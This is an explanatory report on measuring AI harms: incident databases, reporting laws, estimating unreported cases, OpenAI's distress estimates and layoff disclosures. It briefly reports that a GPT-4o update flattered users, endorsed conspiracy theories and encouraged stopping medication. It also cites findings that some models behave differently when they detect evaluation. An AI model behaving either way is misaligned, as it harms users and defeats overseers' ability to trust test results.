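| Claims the model flagged | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Share an official checked | 100% | 100% |
| Valid claimants wrongly investigated | 4,000 | 2,500 |
| Irregular claims investigated | 1,000 | 950 |

"Share of referrals checked by an official" is 100% in both halves even though the harm differs by 1,500 people, so the office should drop it. "Share of referrals with a phone call first" rises from 0% to 100% as wrong investigations fall by more than a third, so it is worth keeping. The table also shows that the calls led officials to close 50 irregular claims they would otherwise have caught. The city has to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable.

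Most organisations won't run an experiment, but they can do a weaker test by comparing teams or months to see whether those with more phone calls had fewer wrong investigations. The comparison can mislead if, say, the best-run teams make more calls and also do more of everything else. It is still better than the usual practice of adopting an indicator because the data are already in the system.

Process indicators are useful even when the office can measure the outcome, mostly because they are faster. An investigation may take months to clear someone, whereas the office can count last week's phone calls on Monday. A process indicator also shows who can act on it, unlike an outcome rate of 8.4%. But its link to the outcome can weaken, especially once staff know that managers are watching the number and may try to improve it for its own sake, so the office should test the link again every year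 or two.

The number of audits posted under Local Law 144 does not yet meet this standard. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether the law is reducing discrimination in hiring, increasing it or making it harder to monitor. The audits may still be useful, and dropping the count now would remove one of the few public sources of information about hiring software. The reasonable course is to keep collecting the count, label it as untested and leave it out of any overall score.

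Some processes, however, are owed to people whether or not they reduce harm. A claimant has a strong case for being told that a model picked out their claim, even if the notice never prevents a wrong investigation. The test still applies to such an indicator, but against the outcome that the process is meant to secure, which for the notice is the share of investigated claimants who know that a model helped select them. If the office sends everyone a notice and only a fifth of them know, it should keep the duty to notify, rewrite the notice and stop reporting the number of notices sent as a success.

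## Counting reported incidents of harm

Only 400 of the 8,000 people whom the invented benefits office wrongly investigated complained, and the office holds the only files on the rest. Human rights groups face a more severe form of this problem, because governments that torture prisoners are unlikely to publish records of it. So they build their own records, one case at a time. OHCHR calls this events-based data and treats it as one of four sources for indicators. The groups code victims' testimony, news reports and court files using a common scheme that covers the kind of violation, the victim, the perpetrator, the place and the date, so that the cases can be counted. Under Chile's military regime, the Chilean Human Rights Commission published monthly totals of known victims under headings such as torture, disappearance and arbitrary political detention. The American Association for the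 Advancement of Science later helped official truth commissions, including those in Guatemala, Peru and Sierra Leone, assess how many violations had occurred.

Civil society groups in Sri Lanka had to agree on shared forms and vocabulary before they could pool their files. The benefit of such a common scheme is that each entry identifies a particular breach of a particular standard, which a national statistic rarely does. But OHCHR warns that these counts may understate the real number, and that comparisons between years or regions may not be valid.

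### What the AI counts include

The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative, collects "harms or near harms" from AI systems in use. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and the editors group reports of the same event under one incident number. In October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). By mid-November 2026 the incident numbers had reached 1,828.

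The OECD uses software to find incidents in the news. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service scans over 150,000 articles a day, and language models sort the AI stories into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. An incident is an event or series of events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or certain other legal protections, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these. In November 2026 the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times the AI Incident Database's total.

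Much of that gap comes from what each project counts. On 10 November 2026 the OECD's monitor logged a hazard based on a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years. It logged another when Bulgaria's ombudsman objected to a proposed law that would let an automated system pick disability decisions for review. The Bulgarian system is similar to the benefits office's model but is not yet in use. The monitor also tends to split long-running stories into several events. It attaches articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD says it is likely to misclassify later ones as separate events.

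Both projects depend on what other people choose to publish. The EU AI Act makes reporting compulsory. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, the developer of a high-risk system must notify the market surveillance authority of the country where a serious incident occurred. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which covers:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
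- a breach of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The developer normally has 15 days to report the incident, starting when either the developer or the deployer becomes aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement of EU law.

The EU AI Act's system for reporting serious incidents has no meaningful total yet because the reporting duty in Article 73, like the monitoring duty in Article 72, most likely will not apply to any systems until December 2027. National authorities will then have to pass every report to the European Commission, but Article 73 does not require anyone to publish the number. A total would also leave out many injuries to patients, because AI medical devices have their own reporting law and only their breaches of fundamental rights are reported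 under Article 73. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a separate duty for developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

In the benefits case, the software company would have to file the report only if the wrong investigations breached a law protecting fundamental rights, and it would make that legal judgement about its own product. DLA Piper notes that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined, and that industry has criticised this. Article 73 also doesn't settle whether the company would file one report or 8,000.

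The AI databases have a similar problem with units. They count events, whereas human rights groups usually count victims. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), published for the AI Incident Database, lists a report that Discord's automated moderation wrongly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images (Incident 1585). It also lists a case in which scammers used an AI-generated picture of a lost puppy to ask a Florida couple for a vet's fee (Incident 1477). Each incident adds one to the total. Recording the number of victims for each event, where known, would be an easy improvement.

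### Why a count can rise when harm does not

Reports in the AI Incident Database rose 50% year on year from 2022 to 2024, and the first ten months of 2025 surpassed the 2024 total. Booth (2026) cited this rise in *TIME* magazine as a sign that AI's potential to cause harm had become clearer. Harm from AI may well have grown, since many more people use it, but the count is weak evidence of how much.

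OHCHR likewise notes that complaints can increase because of an awareness campaign, easier filing, more trust in the body that handles them, or the prospect of compensation. It recommends combining complaint data with other sources, such as victim surveys, before drawing conclusions about violations.

An AI incident has to pass more stages than a complaint. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the route into a public database as a funnel with six filters, whose biases multiply. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, make a record that survives, and get that record to a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definitions.

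Suppose, for illustration, that half of all cases get through each of the six filters. Then 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%, reach the database. If 55% get through each filter instead, about 2.8% reach the database, and the count rises by 77% although no more people have been harmed. That increase is larger than the 50% a year that Booth reports.

Harm is more likely to be reported and recorded if it is sudden, dramatic, new and obviously due to AI, and if its victims speak English and have the resources to draw attention to it. A needless investigation into a benefits claim has almost none of these features. Of the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026, Atherton put eight in a group for public-sector power, civil rights and automated decisions by institutions, and 27 in a group for scams and impersonation.

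Some of the growth also depends on what the editors happened to research. The database added 101 incidents from August to October 2025, judging by the numbering in an earlier roundup by Atherton, then 108 and 109 in the next two quarters, and 148 from May to July 2026. At least 15 of the 148 came from Kosovo, where AI-generated videos around an election had led Atherton to search the local press and then work backwards through older stories. Without those 15, the increase over the previous quarter falls from 36% to 22%. Atherton warns readers against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. The search was still worth doing because it preserved cases that the international press had mostly ignored.

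Comparisons between companies have the same weakness. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links OpenAI to more of them than any company registered with the US financial regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. But according to the study, databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. OpenAI also has a vast number of users, so its high count reflects some mixture of harm, widespread use and media attention.

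News coverage can also push the count down. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, notes that public interest in AI inflates the number of reports, while individual failures become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. It tentatively concludes that growing under-reporting far outweighs the extra attention. If so, the database's growth understates the true growth in incidents.

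According to the front page of the OECD's monitor, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to get more media attention. This fall is weak evidence that AI has become safer, because the share also depends on how much other AI news is published. If the number of stories about AI companies' stock prices doubled, for example, the share would fall without anybody being safer. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, the OECD's analysis of 14 themes in the monitor, also uses shares of coverage, so a theme's share can fall because journalists wrote more about the others.

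Incident counts also depend on the standard that the people counting apply. When human rights monitors gain better access to prisons or start to record abuses they used to overlook, a government can look worse even though it treats people no worse than before. The same could easily happen with AI. Suppose an editor reads 200 reports a year about AI errors in public offices. In the first year she counts only cases in which someone lost money, and finds 40. In the second year she also counts people who had to prove their innocence, and finds 100. The count is two and a half times as high, although the offices have behaved as before.

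The obvious remedy is to recode the first year's reports by the second year's rule. The OECD, which changed its classification method in November 2024, is re-annotating its older entries in this way. Recoding works only if the old reports contain the details needed to apply the new rule, and it can't recover reports that nobody wrote because the harm didn't seem worth mentioning at the time. Some of the apparent increase will therefore remain after recoding.

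*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* goes further and tries to model the distortions. Its demonstration aims to separate real changes in risk from spikes in interest by combining incident data with estimates of how much people use each kind of system, a correction for reporting delays, and Google search data as a measure of public attention. The correction for delay seems the safest of these, because the usual delay can be estimated from past reports. The correction for attention is riskier, since serious harm also leads people to search for a subject. If harm has really increased, a model that attributes the whole spike in reports to attention would miss it.

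### Estimating the cases that nobody reported

Statisticians who study human rights violations can estimate how many cases are missing from their records by comparing two separate lists of victims, if the lists have enough detail to show who is on both. Ecologists use the same idea to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many fish in the next catch have marks.

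In the benefits case, the first list is the 400 people who complained. Suppose a legal-aid service has also helped 200 of the people wrongly investigated, and 10 people are on both lists, so 5% of the legal-aid clients complained. If legal-aid clients complain as often as other victims, the 400 complainants are 5% of all victims, which gives a total of 400 / 0.05 = 8,000, although the two lists contain only 590 different people. The general formula multiplies the lengths of the two lists and divides by the overlap, which here is 400 × 200 / 10.

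The estimate depends heavily on the overlap between the two lists, which is small. Even if people join the lists independently, chance could easily produce an overlap of 4 to 16, which would give totals from 20,000 down to 5,000. If misspelled names hide two of the ten matches, the estimate rises to 10,000.

The bigger problem is the assumption that people join the two lists independently. Someone who has lost a month's income is more likely both to complain and to see a lawyer, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate smaller. With 40 people on both lists, the formula gives 400 × 200 / 40 = 2,000, a quarter of the true figure. If the legal-aid service instead tells its clients not to bother with the complaints desk, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high.

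Splitting the victims into groups of similar people can help. Suppose the office stopped payments to 1,000 of the 8,000 people during their investigations, and those 1,000 were much more likely to seek help of either kind.

| | Lost payments | Kept payments | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly investigated (true number) | 1,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 |
| Complained | 260 | 140 | 400 |
| Got legal aid | 150 | 50 | 200 |
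| On both lists | 39 | 1 | 40 |
| Estimate from the formula | 1,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |

The formula gives the right answers when applied to each group separately, and these add up to 8,000, but it misses 6,000 people when applied to everyone together. In practice, the estimate of 7,000 would be unreliable, because it rests on one person being on both lists, and a second such person would halve it. The statistician also has to know which characteristic to group people by. A third list, perhaps from an ombudsman, would help to show whether people on one list tend to be on another, but it would not reveal people who stay off all three because they fear the authorities.

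The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor would make a poor pair of lists for estimating the total number of incidents. Both rely mainly on the news, so a story that gets into one is likely to be in the other, and the result would at best estimate the number of newsworthy incidents. Better lists would come from sources that people reach by different routes, such as a legal-aid service, a regulator and a household survey. Combining such sources is currently hard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that the voluntary incident repositories lack both interoperability and mandatory participation.

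### People and harms on no list

The formula works only if every victim has some chance of appearing on each list. Suppose the office's investigators went through the bank records of 3,000 of the 8,000 without telling them. Both lists would then draw only on the other 5,000 people. The expected overlap would be 16, so the estimate would be 400 × 200 / 16 = 5,000, even if every name was matched correctly.

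AI makes this kind of invisibility fairly common. A claimant who gets a letter from an investigator knows that something has happened, even if they don't know that a model picked them out, and the office can supply that fact from its own records. But a job applicant whom a screening tool rejects may never hear back, and a resident whom a chatbot wrongly tells that they don't qualify for a benefit has no reason to think anything went wrong. Such people won't complain, go to a lawyer or talk to a journalist about it, and comparing lists that all omit them can't add them to the count.

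Other harms are missing because they develop gradually. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children from three public repositories, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's. It warns that the repositories probably under-count growing dependence on a chatbot, subtle persuasion and long-running emotional difficulties, because these rarely produce a reportable event. Every account came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none from a child.

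The OECD's definition of an incident includes a series of events, so it can cover harm that builds up slowly. But such harm is counted only if someone notices the series and writes a news story about it.

### Asking the people affected

One proposed remedy is to collect reports directly from the people who deal with a system. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes a mechanism through which people affected by one particular AI system report experiences they think were harmful. The organisation running the mechanism combines the reports over time to find patterns, and acts when the patterns meet some condition, such as an unusual number of similar complaints after an update. An incident database does little of this because it covers every AI system at once and mostly holds news events, which are of little use beyond tallying.

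One model for Dai and colleagues is VAERS, the US system for reporting suspected side effects of vaccines. A single report proves very little, so analysts check whether a condition is reported more often after a given vaccine than its background rate would predict. Doctors were the first to notice cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination, and later analysis of the reports helped to show that the elevated risk was confined to younger men. By contrast, the US consumer finance regulator passes each complaint it receives to the bank concerned, which must respond. Academics have found troubling trends in the regulator's complaint database, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from analysing the complaints together.

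The closest thing to a test of combining public reports about AI came by accident in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users complained on Twitter that it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues suspect that likes and retweets served as a crude way of combining reports. At around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of talking to ChatGPT, but the response was less decisive. The researchers think Reddit's individual stories added up less visibly, though they accept that the second problem was also harder to fix. Two cases can't settle why the responses differed, but they do show that social media draws attention to problems that make good posts, a bias similar to that of the incident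 databases.

The proposal is an improvement for slow harms. A report can describe weeks of conversation as well as a single exchange, and reporters can include a user's friends and family, who may notice a delusion before the user does. The proposal helps less when people don't know that a system affected them. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that people may also not know they can report, or may find it too much trouble. Others may file false reports to damage a company. As of June 2026, the researchers knew of no public mechanism of this kind for AI in mainstream use, so nobody knows how serious these problems would be.

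Incident reports can give early warning that harm is increasing, but they are a poor measure of how much. At the benefits office, the model's update at the end of June raised the number of wrong investigations from 3,000 in the first half of the year to 5,000 in the second. If 5% of victims file a report in both halves, reports rise from 150 to 250, and someone reading them as they arrive would have reason to look at the new version long before the annual figures came out. But if the office also starts advertising the reporting form in July, and 10% of victims then use it, reports rise from 150 to 500. They more than triple, while the harm grows by two-thirds.

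A similar difficulty arises when one group reports harm less readily than another. An earlier method by Dai and others handles this by assuming a limit on how far reporting rates can differ. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and people in A are at most 1.5 times as likely as people in B to report a given harm. If A files three times as many reports as B, it must suffer at least twice as much harm. This conclusion depends on the 1.5 limit, which needs support from outside evidence, such as a survey asking a random sample of each group whether they were harmed and whether they reported it.

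Someone also has to run the reporting mechanism. A developer can connect reports to model versions and fix the fault, but it can also ignore the findings or keep them private. An outside body has neither the data nor the power to change the system, and often lacks stable funding. Dai and colleagues mention UberCheats, a browser extension that was once praised as an outside check on Uber and no longer exists. The benefits office, as a customer, can press its supplier and change its own practice, but it is also the party that wrongly investigated people. An ombudsman with a protected budget would probably be a better choice. The office could print the ombudsman's address on every letter that opens an investigation. It would also have to disclose how many letters it sent, because otherwise nobody could tell whether 250 reports was a lot.

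## Estimating how common a harm is

Whether 250 reports is a lot depends on the rate of harm, which is the number of people harmed divided by the number exposed over a stated period. The invented benefits office can calculate this rate because it has a list of everyone who claimed benefits. Outsiders have no such list for most AI systems, so they have to estimate the rate from surveys, official records or the usage logs of the company that runs the system.

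| | Surveys | Official records | Company usage logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom they miss | People who don't answer, don't remember or never knew | People who had no contact with the public body | People who use other products, and whatever happens after a conversation |
| How soon figures arrive | Usually months | Weeks to years | Days |
| Who controls them | Whoever commissions the survey | The public body, which may be the one under scrutiny | The company |

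Only a survey is likely to reach people who didn't claim a benefit because a chatbot gave them bad advice. But the people who were harmed may be the least willing to answer. Suppose the benefits office surveys its valid claimants, 8.4% of whom it wrongly investigated. If 30% of the investigated claimants reply and 60% of the others do, the survey would give a rate of 4.4%. A larger sample wouldn't correct this, because the investigated claimants would still be less likely to reply.

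Surveys also work badly for rare harms. If a harm affects 0.15% of people, a survey of 2,000 will find about three of them, and sometimes none. If 1% of the unaffected respondents misread the question and answer yes, they add about 20 false positives, raising the estimate to 1.15%. A large company can avoid small samples by examining the usage logs of millions of users, but false positives remain a problem.

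### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of a mental health emergency, or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, in a given week. These are probably the best-known estimates from usage logs.

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in undesired responses in live use |
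|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% |

OpenAI first wrote detailed guides to identifying each kind of conversation and had outside mental health experts review the definitions. A detection system then flagged conversations that seemed to match. The company called the results an initial analysis and warned that they might change significantly as its methods and users changed.

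The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* multiplies these small percentages by 800 million weekly users, which gives 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning or intent and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. The same calculation gives 1.2 million for emotional reliance. Adding the three figures would count some people twice, because a user can show more than one kind of sign.

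A weekly rate is also hard to convert into a yearly one. A rate of 0.15% a week is 0.15% a year if the same people show signs every week, and 7.8% if different people do so each week. The yearly rate must lie between these figures, but OpenAI did not report it. The columns for users and messages also measure slightly different things. In the row on suicide, the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

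Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 of the models' responses and agreed with one another 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. This agreement doesn't validate the estimates, which depend on whether the user was in crisis, and OpenAI reported no agreement rate for that question. Some agreement also happens by chance, so two clinicians who each marked 80% of responses as desirable at random would agree 68% of the time.

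None of the three percentages measures ChatGPT's effect on users. A person who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts may have had them for years, and OpenAI points out that emotional distress exists in every society, so some users of any popular product will be in distress. The rate could rise because ChatGPT made people worse, or because people who were already unwell found it comforting and came back more often. Telling these explanations apart requires a comparison, such as a trial that assigns some people to use a chatbot and others not to.

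Emotional reliance is closer to being an effect of ChatGPT, since nobody can become attached to ChatGPT without using it. OpenAI's guide covers attachment at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations, but the log contains only the text of the conversation. A message saying that the user prefers talking to AI doesn't show whether they have stopped seeing their friends.

For holding the company to account, a better indicator would be the number of people in crisis who received a bad response. The last column of OpenAI's table gives the percentage fall in undesired responses since the version of GPT-5 released in mid-August 2025, but not the rates before and after, which are needed to calculate that number. For users showing signs of suicidal planning, a 65% fall could mean that the rate went from 10% to 3.5%, or from 40% to 14%. If each of the 1.2 million people had one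 conversation showing such signs, about 42,000 people a week would still receive a bad response in the first case and 168,000 in the second.

In OpenAI's own tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the new model behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, against 77% for the previous version. But OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, so 9% is not the failure rate for ordinary users. Live data would also help because some models may behave differently in tests. Rao and colleagues cite findings that some can detect when someone is evaluating them.

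### How detection errors distort a rare rate

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its detection system must tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. It compares this to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. A test's sensitivity is the share of affected people it flags, and its specificity is the share of unaffected people it does not flag. OpenAI published neither for its system, so the figures below are invented.

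Take 1,000,000 users, of whom 1,500 (0.15%) are truly affected, and a system with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity.

| | Truly affected | Not affected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | about 1,000 | about 2,350 |
| Not flagged | 150 | about 997,500 | about 997,650 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

The system wrongly flags only one in a thousand unaffected users, but there are so many unaffected users that 43% of the people it flags are false positives. Using the share of users flagged to estimate the rate of harm would give 0.235%, more than one and a half times the true rate.

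Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, two epidemiologists, published a correction for this in 1978. The flagged share is made up of affected people whom the test caught and unaffected people whom it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

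With the numbers above, that is (0.00235 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.00135 ÷ 0.899, which is 0.15%.

The formula is exact, but it needs a very accurate figure for specificity. If the analyst uses 99.8% when the true specificity is 99.9%, the corrected rate comes out at 0.04%. If she uses 99.7%, the formula gives a negative rate, which is at least an obvious error. Measuring specificity that precisely takes a great many clinical reviews. Suppose clinicians review 10,000 users known to be unaffected and count how many the system flagged. They should find about 10, but chance could easily make it anywhere from 4 to 17, which would put the corrected rate anywhere from 0.22% down to 0.07%.

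Reviewing only the flagged users takes much less work. If clinicians look at a random 500 of the 2,350 and confirm 57% of them, the system has caught about 1,350 real cases. Dividing by the 90% sensitivity gives 1,500 again, and the margin of error for the prevalence from sampling is only about 0.01 percentage points either way. The sensitivity is still hard to estimate, because that requires finding the 150 cases the system missed among nearly a million unflagged users. A random sample of 10,000 of those users would contain one or two. All of this also assumes that clinicians can tell from the text alone who is truly affected.

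Errors distort trends as well as levels. If the company improves the system's specificity from 99.9% to 99.95% and nothing else changes, the flagged share falls by 21%, although just as many users are in crisis. If instead the system stays the same and the number of users in crisis halves, the flagged share falls by only 29%, because the false positives remain. A reader who saw only the flagged shares might well think these were similar improvements. OpenAI fairly warned that its later measurements might not be directly comparable with earlier ones, but it could fix much of this problem by running the old and new systems on the same week of conversations and publishing both results.

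OpenAI didn't state whether it had corrected its own percentages for such errors. If 0.15% is simply the flagged share, and the system had the invented error rates above, the true rate would be about 0.06%, or some 445,000 people a week instead of 1.2 million. But the system's specificity must be higher than the invented figure for at least one condition. If it flagged only 0.07% of users for psychosis or mania, it can't have wrongly flagged more than about 0.07%, so its specificity for that condition was at least 99.93%. Even then, anywhere from almost none to almost all of the 0.07% could be mistakes.

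An error rate for messages also can't be used as an error rate for users, because mistakes add up when a system checks each message separately. A system that wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000 would wrongly flag about 0.5% of people who send 50 harmless messages in a week. The people who use ChatGPT most would then look the most troubled, merely because the system had more chances to be wrong about them.

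### What usage logs leave out

Companies also analyse their logs for purposes other than safety, and the results can help in deciding where to look for harm. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI data showing that practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1% of requests, while coding help has fallen to 4.6%. A rise in practical advice, for instance, would be a good reason to check whether the advice about benefits is right.

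Shares like these are still a weak guide to how many people are exposed. Writing could fall from 34% to 21% of requests while the number of writing requests rose, if total requests grew by more than 62%. People may also switch to another company's product. If programmers move from ChatGPT to a separate coding tool, their requests disappear from ChatGPT's log, but any harm from AI-written code continues.

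Privacy protections can hide harms, especially rare ones. Anthropic's Clio, for example, uses a language model to summarise conversations without personal details, groups similar summaries and leaves out groups that are too small, so that analysts can study patterns without reading what individuals wrote. This design works well for learning what most people do with a chatbot, but a harm that affects a few dozen people in a distinctive way may fall below the minimum group size. A company would have to search for such a harm deliberately, as OpenAI did.

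A larger gap is that logs usually don't record what happens after a conversation. A log can show that a chatbot told a resident they didn't qualify for a benefit, but usually not whether the resident did qualify, whether they applied anyway, or how they paid the rent. Linking conversations to benefit records would answer these questions, but few people would want a chatbot company and a benefits office to share such data, with good reason.

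Use of open-weight models may not be logged at all, since anyone can run one privately, and a hosting company has records only of its own customers. Surveys and official records are the only other sources for these systems. These gaps also limit what anyone can conclude from a fall in one company's figures. If a company makes its chatbot stricter about conversations on suicide, and some users switch to a companion app built on an open-weight model, the company's rate falls, but those users may be no safer.

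Outsiders can sometimes see a company's logs, mostly because the company lets them. In August 2026 the evaluator Transluce published a test of how 77 variants of AI systems respond to users in a mental health crisis. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic helped to make the simulated users realistic by providing anonymised information about how real people use ChatGPT and Claude for mental health support. Transluce found that newer models respond much better to people in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggle with less clear-cut cases, such as role-play about suicide. The test is good evidence of how the models respond, but it can't show how many real users are in crisis, because the evaluators chose how many to simulate.

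Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a way to get data without relying on companies' goodwill. They can apply to a national regulator for access to data held by very large online platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern "systemic risks", which include serious harm to people's mental well-being. The company can ask the regulator to change a request if answering it would expose trade secrets or create a security risk.

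The duty may not cover chatbots. It applies only to services that the European Commission has designated as platforms, which spread users' content to the public, or as search engines. A chatbot that searches the web somewhat resembles a search engine, but a private conversation with a chatbot fits neither category. If the duty does apply, the most valuable request would probably be for a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations, which clinicians independent of the company could review on its premises. This would supply the missing error rates without publishing any conversations.

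### New York's unticked box

Official records have a different weakness, because the people who fill them in may have no reason to answer. New York State's version of the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires larger employers to give notice of mass layoffs. In March 2025 the state's labour department added a question asking whether "technological innovation or automation" had contributed. Employers tick a box if it did, and name the technology. According to the National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026), more than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year and none ticked the box. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) also reports none in the year after the change, though this may be the same count.

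If automation had contributed to 5% of those layoffs and every employer had answered accurately, the chance of seeing no ticks in 160 notices would be less than 1 in 3,000. If the true share were 1%, the chance would be about 1 in 5. The record is therefore compatible with automation contributing to very few of New York's mass layoffs, or with employers not reporting it.

The second explanation is more plausible than it would be for a well-designed form. The state added the question without amending the law, so employers may not know whether they have to answer. It is also unclear what counts as automation and whether automation must be the only cause of the layoffs or just one of them. An unticked box could mean that automation was not a cause, that the employer preferred not to say, or that the employer skipped the question.

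Employers mention AI more freely outside the state notices. Giella cites figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoff announcements, which attributed 142,393 US job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026. These made up 21% of all cuts. The number attributed to AI by the same point in 2025 was 54,694. The two sources aren't directly comparable, because one counts jobs nationally and the other counts notices in a single state, over a mostly earlier period. Employers also have different incentives in each case. A company may tell investors it is replacing staff with AI in order to sound efficient, even if the real reason is falling sales, but it gains nothing by telling the state. Neither source measures how many jobs AI has eliminated, which would take a study of comparable jobs with and without AI.

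New York's labour department could test its form by listing the companies that publicly blamed AI for job cuts in the state and checking how many ticked the box. If ten such companies had filed notices and none had ticked it, the form's sensitivity would be close to zero, at least for layoffs that employers attribute to AI, and the department could stop treating blank boxes as evidence that AI was not involved.

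Other laws try to get more information from employers. Under California's SB 951, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, employers must disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination. The law firm Littler notes in *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* that the law leaves the existing size thresholds and penalties unchanged. It takes effect in July 2027, Giella reports, and the state will then have to publish quarterly totals. Connecticut has had a disclosure rule for layoff notices since October 2026. A statutory duty avoids one of the ambiguities in New York's approach, because employers can't assume that the question is optional, but they still have to decide what caused their own layoffs.

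Layoff notices also miss people who were never hired. A company that stops replacing staff who leave may shrink its workforce by a fifth without laying anyone off. The AI Labor Information Act, which New York's legislature passed in 2026, would cover this. According to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), it would require listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year how many workers AI displaced, how many hours it cut, how many positions they left unfilled because of it, and how many jobs it created. In late August the bill's sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it. An annual report is the better design because, like a compulsory declaration for the city's hiring audits, it would let the state distinguish employers with nothing to report from those that did not respond.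 The figures would still come from employers, though, and some of them will guess.

### Designing a rate that others can check

A rate is usable as an outcome indicator only if it has a defined harm, a denominator and a known error rate, and if someone independent of the party being judged collects it repeatedly. OpenAI's estimates have the first two. The box on New York's notices has a rough denominator, the number of notices, but what employers should report is not clearly defined.

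Defining the harm deserves the most work, because a vague definition undermines every later step. In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) describe a process that starts with the worries of the people who use, run or live with a system and turns each one into a named, observable concept before anyone picks a metric. In their example, a rail company wants to use AI to screen job applicants. The question "Are employees over-relying on the tool?" becomes the concept of over-reliance. The company then asks what behaviour would reveal it, and whether that behaviour could be seen in a laboratory test or only by observing people at work. They argue that evaluators who skip this step are left with "brittle proxies", numbers that look rigorous but drift away from what they are meant to measure.

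A harm must be defined specifically enough to measure. In the case of the misinformed resident, "chatbots mislead people about benefits" is too vague. A measurable version is that an eligible resident asked a chatbot about the benefit in the past 12 months, the chatbot told them they didn't qualify, and they did not apply. Survey questions can cover each part separately.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a survey team interviews 5,000 eligible residents, whether or not they claimed. Of these, 2,000 had asked a chatbot about the benefit, and 400 of those never applied. Sixty of the 400 remember the chatbot saying they didn't qualify. The team asks to see the conversations, and 40 of the 60 still have them. Thirty of those 40 conversations contain the wrong advice, so the team assumes that 75% of the 60, or 45 people, were wrongly told they didn't qualify.

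Those 45 people give three different rates:

- 45 of 400, or 11%, of the people who asked a chatbot and never applied
- 45 of 2,000, or 2.3%, of the people who asked a chatbot
- 45 of 5,000, or 0.9%, of all eligible residents

The first rate will make the best headline, but it greatly overstates the risk of asking the chatbot because it leaves out everyone who was advised correctly and went on to claim. The second is the right measure of that risk, and the third shows the size of the problem for the city. A survey that interviewed only people who hadn't claimed would be cheaper, but it could produce only the first rate. None of the three shows that people didn't apply because of the advice.

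The team's check of the saved conversations gives only a partial error rate for the survey. The 20 people who had deleted theirs may have remembered less accurately than the rest, and others may have forgotten the bad advice. The team could test for forgotten advice by asking a few dozen of the other 340 non-applicants to reread their conversations.

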